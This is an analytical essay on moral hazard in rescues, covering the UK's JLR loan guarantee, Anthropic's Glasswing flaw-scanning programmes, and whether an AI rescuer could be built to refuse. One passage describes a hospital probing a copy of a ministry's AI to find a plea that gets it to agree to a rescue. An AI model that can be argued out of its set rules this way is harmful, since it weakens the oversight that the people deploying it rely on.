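British companies can base their expectations of government help on a recent rescue, while investors can only guess whether the Federal Reserve would aid the US Treasury. In September 2025 the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) after a cyber attack. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production* described this as the first known case of the government giving a company financial help in direct response to such an attack. AI companies now offer a different kind of help by searching other people's software for flaws before attackers find them.

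### The Jaguar Land Rover guarantee

The attack began in late August 2025 and stopped JLR's factories for several weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which grades British cyber incidents by severity, estimated that it cost the country £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Most of that was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. A business minister told Parliament that JLR supported about 34,000 jobs directly and another 120,000 in its supply chain (McDonald, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover*).

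According to The Record's *UK government to be guarantor for Jaguar Land Rover loan*, JLR's five-year loan comes from a commercial bank, and the government repays the bank if JLR cannot. Like the emergency borrowing of English councils, the guarantee costs the government almost nothing at the time.

The government bypassed two safeguards within days to provide the guarantee. It came from a state agency, UK Export Finance, under a scheme that normally supports investment. The agency had previously guaranteed 80% of a £625 million loan to JLR for that purpose, which left the banks with a fifth of the risk. This time its chief executive warned the business secretary, Peter Kyle, that the deal would breach the agency's exposure limits (GTR, *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits*). Kyle instructed it to go ahead, according to the letters in the UK Government's *Government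 supports Jaguar Land Rover through provision of a guarantee*. Parliament normally gets 14 sitting days to consider such a liability, but ministers skipped that period because JLR's need was urgent (Parallel Parliament, *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability*, 2025). Since most rescues happen in emergencies, a rule that ministers can waive in an emergency does little to prevent them.

According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), Kyle argued that supporting JLR was faster than helping its smaller suppliers one by one, and said JLR would decide when to draw the loan. It is unclear how much JLR drew or how much reached the suppliers. When an MP asked about the suppliers' share in March 2026, the reply restated the £1.5 billion ceiling and the five-year term (McDonald, 2026, *Jaguar Land Rover*).

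### Whether the guarantee rewards weak security

Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warned that companies might now see no need to buy cyber insurance or invest in security. The Financial Times' *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025) quoted him calling this "the real moral hazard issue".

His warning is more convincing about insurance than about security. A guaranteed loan, like an insurance payout, provides cash after an attack, but it does not make up for lost sales. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on the full £1.5 billion by two percentage points, JLR would save at most £150 million over five years, before any fee. JLR made £14 million before tax and exceptional items in the year of the attack, according to its *Annual Report FY25/26* (2026), compared with £2.5 billion before tax the year before. American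 tariffs also hurt its results, but any manager reading them would still see that a cyber attack can be damaging even with a state guarantee.

JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance. Insurance Edge's *The JLR Cyber Attack Highlights The `Uninsurable’ Risks in Modern Economies* (2025) repeats this from Sky News, which was quoting Insurance Times. Even if the report is right, it does not show that JLR was counting on the state, because there had been no earlier rescue of this kind. A company with profits of £2.5 billion might have chosen to carry the risk itself. It would be more informative to check whether other large manufacturers have cut their cover since, but no known study has done so.

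A company has a reason to spend too little on security even if it expects no rescue, because others bear some of the losses from an attack, as JLR's suppliers did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cost a carmaker 500 and its suppliers 400. Better security costs 30 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 5%. That saves the country 45 a year on average but saves the carmaker only 25, so the carmaker does not buy it. If a guarantee would be worth 40 to the carmaker after an attack, its saving falls from 25 to 23. The guarantee makes the problem slightly worse, but the carmaker would have underspent without it. A grant that covered the carmaker's whole loss would be far more damaging, because better security would then save it nothing.

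In *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack shows that governments must provide post-incident support*, Nurse, Johansmeyer and Mott (2025) argue that cautious government help can prevent unemployment and lost investment that would cost more in the long run. They accept that badly designed help would encourage companies to take excessive risks. Their case is stronger if a foreign state was responsible, since few companies can keep out a hostile government's hackers. Experts quoted in Muncaster's *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (2026) saw signs of Kremlin-backed hackers in the attack.

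Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, objects mainly that the government acted without criteria. In remarks republished on longform.social, he said most people would expect the state to step in after some attacks, but that it should do so within a framework. He suggested compulsory insurance, tax breaks for insurance, or published principles on what would trigger help. He was still asking for this in March 2026, six months after the guarantee. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government introduced in November 2025 covered essential services and companies that run other organisations' computer systems, but not carmakers.

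### Who gets free AI help

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. In the same document, Anthropic promises to donate $4 million to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, and which volunteers often maintain. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that $2.5 million went to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

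About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it announced a grant fund and opened scans to paying customers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October, it began offering free scans to open-source projects, on the terms set out in its *OSS Scanner*.

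| Programme | Who can use it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations that run or write critical software | Anthropic, up to $100 million in usage credits |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Organisations that help secure open-source projects | Anthropic, $35 million in usage credits |
| OSS Scanner | Established open-source projects that matter to security | Anthropic |
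| Claude Security | Business customers scanning their own code | The customer, at normal usage rates |

Eligibility for the free help depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people, and OSS Scanner's criteria include how many users and other projects rely on a piece of software. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it resembles the reasoning that makes a bank too big to fail, because a software maker qualifies by being important, whether or not it has been careful.

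Anthropic's stated motive is also a fear of spillovers. In June it expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, and it wanted defenders to prepare. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells similar scans. A company that helps for either reason could stop when the emergency passes or when it no longer needs the marketing, so a software maker would be unwise to count on this help for ten years.

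OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and fix flaws, according to TechInformed. OpenAI said it would scan some non-commercial open-source projects for free. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that CodeMender, its tool that writes repairs, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had checked each one before submission.

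### Many flaws found, few repaired

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 without outside review. The projects had repaired 629.

That is 12% of the flaws reported. In May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). The share repaired has doubled since then, but the number of reported flaws still unrepaired has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these will turn out to be false alarms.

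*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower figure of 217 repairs. This is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list on the same site, and it is unclear why the two totals differ. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its results (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

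VulnCheck also compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is too harsh because nobody can repair a flaw they have not heard about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found only part of it justified. It notes that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, so the open-source figures may miss much of the benefit.

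VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with discovering, and takes this as a sign that the flaws matter little. But the programme aims to find flaws before attackers do, so the figure would also be low if the programme were succeeding.

Repairs are slow because people still have to check each report, write a fix and test it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human reviewers are the company's bottleneck. OSS Scanner avoids this bottleneck by sending reports straight to maintainers, the people who look after a project. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues that this solves Anthropic's problem but helps only maintainers who have time to check the reports. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such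 reports and rejected 19. The other six were real but minor. longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

For most open-source projects, Anthropic's programme is less than a rescue because it finds the faults but leaves the maintainers to repair them. A volunteer who receives 45 reports has more work than before.

### What the help does to makers' own effort

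Volunteers have no security budget to cut when help arrives, and nobody pays them to be careful. In the earlier effort formula, managers take care in order to keep their jobs, which is not why volunteers write software. Repairing their software for free should therefore do little or nothing to weaken their incentive to be careful. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that open-source software needs sustained investment as well as fixes, and many projects have never had that investment.

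Profitable companies build volunteers' code into their products and could pay for its upkeep. If an AI company pays instead, it is partly rescuing those companies, and they may have less reason to start contributing.

Free repair can replace money that profitable vendors would have spent themselves. Suppose a scan and its repairs cost 10. One vendor would lose 15 if the flaws stayed, so it would have bought the scan anyway. Giving it away saves the vendor 10 and makes nobody safer. A second vendor would lose only 6, so it would not have paid, even though its customers would lose another 20. Here free repair produces a net gain of 16. But if the second vendor comes to expect free repair, it may test its next product less thoroughly.

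Anthropic's newer terms partly separate these groups, since business customers pay for scans while open-source projects get them free. The original Glasswing credits did not make this distinction, and several launch partners are among the most profitable companies in the world. These partners might still have spent less on scans without the credits, particularly when the model was new and unproven.

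AI can also make it easier to take precautions. In a trial with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a Claude model found 22 flaws in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to check software before releasing it. This suggests they are taking more care, but Anthropic supplies the model, and its account does not show whether the partners cut other security spending.

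No known study measures whether free AI repair makes software makers more or less careful. Researchers could compare projects that join OSS Scanner with similar ones that do not, measuring how many new flaws each release contains and how fast the makers fix flaws that others report. They would have to adjust for Anthropic aiming the service at projects that already keep up with serious reports. Google's OSS-Fuzz, the free testing service that OSS Scanner is modelled on, has run since 2016 and would provide a longer record.

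These programmes put pressure on makers because a maker that ignores a report risks public exposure. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available, as Anthropic explained in its first progress report on Glasswing. But publishing an unrepaired flaw also endangers the software's users, so the finder will want to threaten publication and then hold back, much as a government that has promised not to rescue a failing firm will want to rescue it anyway.

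### Keeping the cost with the maker

Attacks also succeed because organisations neglect their own defences, and a software repair protects users only once they install it. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI tools. According to CyberScoop, it judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If that is right, an expectation of rescue that made software users and makers less careful would lead to large losses.

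Liability could restore some of that care. If the second vendor in the example had to pay its customers' losses of 20, leaving the flaws in place would cost it 26, and it would buy the scan for 10 without a subsidy. Enforcing liability is easier than refusing help, because someone can repair the software at once and the courts can decide later who pays. But software licences usually exclude most claims. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving negligence. Businesses cannot use it to recover lost output, so it would not have helped JLR's suppliers.

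The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates makers before anyone suffers a loss. It requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to design them securely and to provide free security updates, for at least five years in most cases. As adopted, the Act required makers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and to give a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

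The Act exempts volunteers who write open-source code without a commercial purpose, and gives the foundations that support them lighter duties. A company that builds such code into a product is responsible for the whole product. If it finds a flaw in the volunteers' part, it must tell them and share any repair it makes. The businesses that profit from the code therefore bear the costs. A vendor can use free AI repairs to meet its duties, but it remains liable to fines if the free help stops. The main duties are still a year away, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

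Before covering a company, insurers can require precautions such as tested backups and a second check when staff log in. These conditions apply only to companies that buy insurance, and companies have less reason to buy it if the state rescues the uninsured. Losses from very large attacks may also exceed what private insurers will cover. An executive at Pool Re, the British reinsurer for terrorism, said that insurers and the government would have to close that gap together.

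A government could offer guarantees only to companies that had bought insurance or passed a security inspection. The promise to refuse everyone else would be hard to keep if a careless company's suppliers were about to fail. Setting up an emergency loan scheme for suppliers in advance would make it easier to let the company bear its own losses. Kyle chose to support JLR directly because he thought it was faster than reaching the suppliers separately, and an existing scheme would remove much of that advantage.

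## Whether an AI rescuer can be bound to refuse

A ministry that has promised to let careless companies fail will be tempted to rescue them once their suppliers are in trouble. If AI carries out the rescues, the ministry might hope to build the refusal into the AI, so that no minister has to resist the pressure. No government or company is known to have tried this. The evidence comes from models of human rescuers and of software, so applying it to an AI rescuer is an inference.

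### When the money has a better use

Human rescuers sometimes refuse because they would rather spend the money on something else. *Soft Budget Constraints and Credit Crunches in Financial Transition* (Berglof and Roland, 1997) models a bank that can either rescue old borrowers or make new loans. Suppose the bank has 10 left to lend, and finishing a bad project would bring in 12. If a new project would bring in 15 on average, the bank refuses the rescue without needing a promise or rule, and its borrowers can predict the refusal. If new projects would bring in only 11, the bank rescues the old one, and the new applicant gets no loan although her project was worth funding. Soft budget constraints can therefore exist alongside a shortage of credit.

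A bank can escape this trap by screening new borrowers better. If screening raised the average return on new loans from 11 to 13, the bank in the example would start refusing rescues. Berglof and Roland add that large banks may therefore be tougher than small ones, because they have more money to spend on screening and more to gain from it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, by contrast, the small banks were the ones that could refuse.

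Qian and Roland (1997), in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*, find a similar effect among local governments that compete for investment. Suppose a county can spend 10 on either saving a firm or building a road. Saving the firm is worth 12 to residents. The road is worth 11 to them in itself and another 4 because it attracts a factory that would otherwise have gone to the next county. The county builds the road, and managers who foresee this reorganise their firms in time. For the country, the road is worth only 11, since the factory has just moved from one county to another. Competition hardens the budget constraint by making roads worth more to each county than they are to the country.

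If AI labour can be copied, a rescuer has less reason to refuse on the grounds that its workers are needed elsewhere. Suppose a ministry's engineers have time for only one job this year. Rebuilding a neglected hospital's records system would be worth 12, and a new booking system for all hospitals would be worth 15, so the neglected hospital has to wait. If the ministry can run as many AI engineers as it likes, at a cost of 2 per job, it will do both, because refusing the hospital no longer frees anyone for other work.

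But computing power is limited, and if the ministry had enough for only one job, it would again choose the booking system. If it could buy more, it would refuse the rescue only when the price per job rose above 12. Scarcity therefore makes the ministry refuse again only while computing is expensive compared with the damage from a failure, and ministers in an emergency could take computing from other work. AI might also make new projects more valuable or help a funder find the good ones, either of which would harden the constraint in Berglof and Roland's model. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

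A ministry could deliberately keep computing scarce. Maskin and Xu summarise a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian in which planners gain from shortages, because a rescue loan is worth little to a manager who cannot buy materials with it. Consumers also face the shortage, but they may still gain overall because fewer bad projects compete with them for goods. Rationing computing would likewise delay careful hospitals along with careless ones. A milder version would charge each department the market price for the computing its agents use. But a finance ministry could refund the charge after a disaster, and departments would come to expect that.

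### One refusal among many providers

Splitting the money between two banks stopped bad projects in Dewatripont and Maskin's model because neither bank could easily finish one alone. But if each AI provider can do the whole job, a single refusal achieves little. If ten providers each had a 90% chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all ten refused would be only 35%. This figure is only an illustration, because the providers face the same laws and publicity, so their decisions would be linked.

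Providers might agree among themselves to refuse, but they could not bind the users of open-weight models, because anyone can download and run the files and the developer cannot take them back after release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the best proprietary results. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that combines several tests, 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

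If every company with a closed model refused, a rescue might therefore come three or four months later. If open models also trailed by 93 days on METR's tasks, they would handle jobs of about 15 hours, while the best public models handle jobs of 27 hours. That gap could matter in a crisis that lasts a weekend, but it would hardly affect a hospital's decision about whether to neglect its software for the next five years.

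Someone still has to run the model, pay for the computing and answer for mistakes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's launch price as half that of Claude Opus 5.5. A hospital that pays for a model out of its own budget has repaired itself without a rescue, so competition between providers makes self-repair cheaper as well as rescue. But competing AI companies cannot promise that help will not come, because a hospital refused by one could turn to another. Only someone whose consent every rescue needs, such as a ministry that controls the hospital's money or patient records, could make that promise.

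### A rescuer that shows its code

Software offers a kind of commitment that people lack, because a program can be inspected before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each give a computer a program instead of choosing an action themselves. Each program can read the others' code before selecting an action.

Tennenholtz's main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Say that two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in an ordinary single round both defect. Now suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most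 1. Neither has a reason to change, and he calls this a program equilibrium.

He also proves that, in any game, programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. This result applies to the rescue problem, at least on paper. The table gives invented payoffs for a hospital and a ministry.

| | Ministry helps | Ministry refuses |
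|---|---|---|
| Hospital takes care | Hospital 4, ministry 4 | Hospital 2, ministry 3 |
| Hospital neglects its systems | Hospital 6, ministry 1 | Hospital 0, ministry 0 |

In both rows, the ministry does better by helping. The hospital can see this, so it neglects its systems and gets 6. If the ministry instead submits a program that helps only when the hospital's program is an agreed text instructing it to take care, the hospital gets 4 by submitting that text and at most 2 otherwise. The ministry's threat to refuse help is believable because the program carries it out, even though the ministry would rather help at that point.

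The players must agree on a programming language, and their programs must be able to read each other and always reach a decision. The set-up also assumes that nobody can replace a program after the other side has relied on it. A hospital meets none of these conditions. It consists of people and equipment, so the ministry's program could not check whether the staff had taken care by reading code. It would need an audit, and audits can make threats of closure less believable, as Crémer argued.

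Comparing texts is also fragile, since a careful hospital whose program differed by one character would get no help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies less fragile programs that simulate their opponents. One of them cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and cooperates if that program does. This stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. At 5%, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average. With three players, however, each simulation sets off 1.9 new ones on average and the number grows exponentially, so a simple version would not work for a ministry dealing with 200 hospitals.

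Simulation suits AI models in one respect, because it works even when nobody can understand the other program by reading it. A hospital could test a copy of the ministry's AI to see whether it really refuses. But the hospital could also use the copy to search for a plea that makes it agree to a rescue. Openness could therefore weaken a rescuer whose refusals depend on judgement, though this is an inference.

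### Instructions that somebody can change

The main difference between a deployed AI model and Tennenholtz's programs is that other people can change what the model does. The ministry that uses it can rewrite its instructions or switch to another supplier. The developer can retrain it, and a government can order the developer to do so.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that current models carry out a request unless it triggers a hard violation of their safety rules. They want agents that sometimes question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. A request to repair a failing hospital's records would seldom look like a violation, so somebody would have to add a rule against it, and whoever added the rule could usually remove it when patients were suffering.

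The developer, rather than the customer, could set the rule requiring the AI to refuse a rescue. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules that customers cannot override with behaviour that customers can adjust. A rule that customers cannot override would bind the ministry but not the developer. The developer would then have the same difficulty committing to refuse that the ministry had, and would also be tempted to relax the rule to please a customer.

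Published documents also leave much to judgement. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a move from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic explained that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Shany says in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though it also ranks priorities and gives many examples.

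Judgement of this kind is useful when an AI has to decide how to help, but it is a poor basis for a threat to refuse a rescue, because a sensible judge who sees a hospital about to close will find good reasons to save it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also says that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it, and a ministry's rescue system might well be one of them. Anthropic can revise the text too, and the January version replaced an earlier one.

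A firm rule could make a hospital more careful only if the hospital knew about it. Ao and Wu point to an emerging standard under which an AI agent publishes a card giving its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not yet certify what the agent will refuse to do.

Whether a rescue can be refused also depends on who can call for it. Maskin and Xu describe a 1992 model by Li in which a bank and an enterprise share ownership, and refinancing goes ahead if either of them wants it. Suppose finishing a project instead of stopping it would lose the bank 0.2 and gain the manager 0.5. The bank would have to pay the manager at least 0.5 to stop the project, which is more than the 0.2 it would save, so it refinances. An AI backstop that a hospital can call on by itself would have the same problem, because the hospital could get a rescue even if the ministry opposed it.

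If a refusal to rescue can be made firm at all, something outside the AI probably has to make it firm, as a court did in Leukerbad's case. A government could give an independent agency sole control of the permissions that AI agents need to enter a hospital's systems. Ministers then couldn't order a rescue on their own, although parliament could still abolish the agency. No government is known to have done this.

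### Help for cooperators only

An AI that refused only careless institutions would still rescue those that had merely been unlucky. Zimmaro and colleagues (2024) studied something like this choice using evolutionary game theory, in which behaviour that earns more becomes more common over time. They added AI agents to a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma. Their "Samaritan" AI cooperated with everyone, while their "Discriminatory" AI cooperated only with cooperators.

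Samaritans produced more human cooperation in slow-moving populations, where people were only slightly more likely to copy those who earned more. Discriminatory AI did better where people were much more likely to copy high earners, because defectors who profit from Samaritans then attract imitators quickly. The comparison gives no general reason to prefer conditional help, and its players are individuals who meet once, not institutions with a history of failures.

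Ao and Wu model people choosing an AI to act for them. They assume that some people are selfish and that others are conditional cooperators, who enjoy mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they expect it in return. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Each person picks either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one. Each side sees the other's choice and must then play a prisoner's dilemma.

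With Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, conditional cooperators must make up at least half the population before they will cooperate without AI. Moral AI lowers that threshold to one sixth, because a conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate and does the same. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, they will therefore cooperate when moral AI is available but not without AI. Selfish people never choose moral AI.

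| Group | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 20% | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI | 13% | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 67% | 1.8 |

Without AI, everybody would have defected and received a payoff of 1. Moral AI leaves nobody materially worse off at first, but selfish people gain most because they exploit those who cannot defect. If the type with the higher payoff spreads, the share of conditional cooperators falls from a third towards a sixth, at which point nobody wants moral AI and everybody defects. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating for this reason.

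Small changes to the assumptions affect when people stop using moral AI. If people see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful, and its use dies out sooner, when the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to about 21%. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, moral AI becomes slightly more attractive to its users because they can sometimes defect. Its use then continues until the share has fallen to about 15.5%, so an unreliable constraint does more damage in the long run.

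A right to refuse makes the largest difference. If people can decline to play after seeing the other side's AI, one possible outcome is that everybody chooses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Selfish people go along with this because they would otherwise have no partners, and selfish and moral people both earn 3. Ao and Wu show that outcomes favouring selfish people also remain possible, so the right to refuse does not guarantee the good result.

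An AI backstop that always helps resembles moral AI in this model, and managers who neglect their systems resemble the selfish players. If boards promoted managers with low maintenance bills, neglect could spread even if no individual manager became more careless. This is an inference, since the model contains no failures or rescues. Refusal is easier in the model than in a real rescue, because a cooperator who declines to meet a likely defector protects herself, while a ministry that declines to save a hospital usually makes its own position worse.

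### Designs that allow for rescue

Since refusal is so hard to guarantee, a safer design would assume that the rescue will happen and settle its terms beforehand, including what the AI may do alone. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions need stricter limits than reversible ones. AI agents could therefore restore a hospital's systems at once, while a person would have to approve cancelling a debt or closing a ward. Other people could decide later who pays and who keeps their job. The weakness is that a careless hospital hopes for a quick, automatic repair, so the later decisions have to provide all of the incentive to be careful.

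A ministry could charge hospitals for rescue in advance. If a repair costs 10 and a hospital with neglected software has a 20% chance of needing one each year, a fair annual fee is 2. For a hospital with well-kept software and a 5% chance, it is 0.5. Maintenance that lowers the risk from 20% to 5% therefore saves a hospital money if it costs less than 1.5 a year. But the hospitals with the highest fees may be the least able to pay, and the ministry would probably rescue one that had not paid. Deducting the fee automatically from each hospital's budget would prevent non-payment, but the ministry could still raise the budgets of the hospitals that complained loudest. The fee would also have to fall with the cost of AI, or hospitals would buy repairs elsewhere.

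A rescuer could also save the service but replace its managers, with AI agents covering some of their work during the change. Maskin and Xu describe a model of banks by Antoine Faure-Grimaud and Jean-Charles Rochet that gives a reason to bring in outsiders. Existing bank managers know the old loans well and can recover more from failing borrowers, so they are more willing to lend again. New managers may be tougher because they know less. But managers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to hide problems, as bank managers do in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Constant AI monitoring might catch some of these problems, but only if it relied on records that the managers could not alter. If a hospital failed because the ministry had underfunded it, dismissing its managers would be unfair and would improve nothing.

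Limits on repeat rescues would give an institution a reason to prevent failures, since a hospital entitled to one free repair every ten years would not want to use it on an avoidable fault. But a strict limit is another promise to refuse, and the ministry would break it when the hospital failed a second time. Terms that become harsher with each rescue are easier to apply, as they were in Italy's recovery plans. The second repair might carry a fee, and the third might bring in an outside commissioner. A hospital could still avoid the harsher terms by disguising a rescue as ordinary technical support, which would be easy if the supplier's AI did the work under an existing contract.

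The ministry would therefore have to define a rescue broadly and publish the details of each one, including what was repaired, what it cost and what the managers gave up. This would give researchers a record of free AI repairs, which otherwise don't appear in anyone's accounts. It might also make managers more careful if they dislike being corrected in public, as tennis officials presumably do. But Swedish municipalities seem to have borrowed more after seeing their neighbours rescued, and a published list of painless repairs would advertise the backstop to every hospital that had not yet used it. If managers were penalised, publishing the penalties along with the repairs should reduce that effect. For banks, immediate publication could start a run, so the authorities would have to delay it until depositors were safe.
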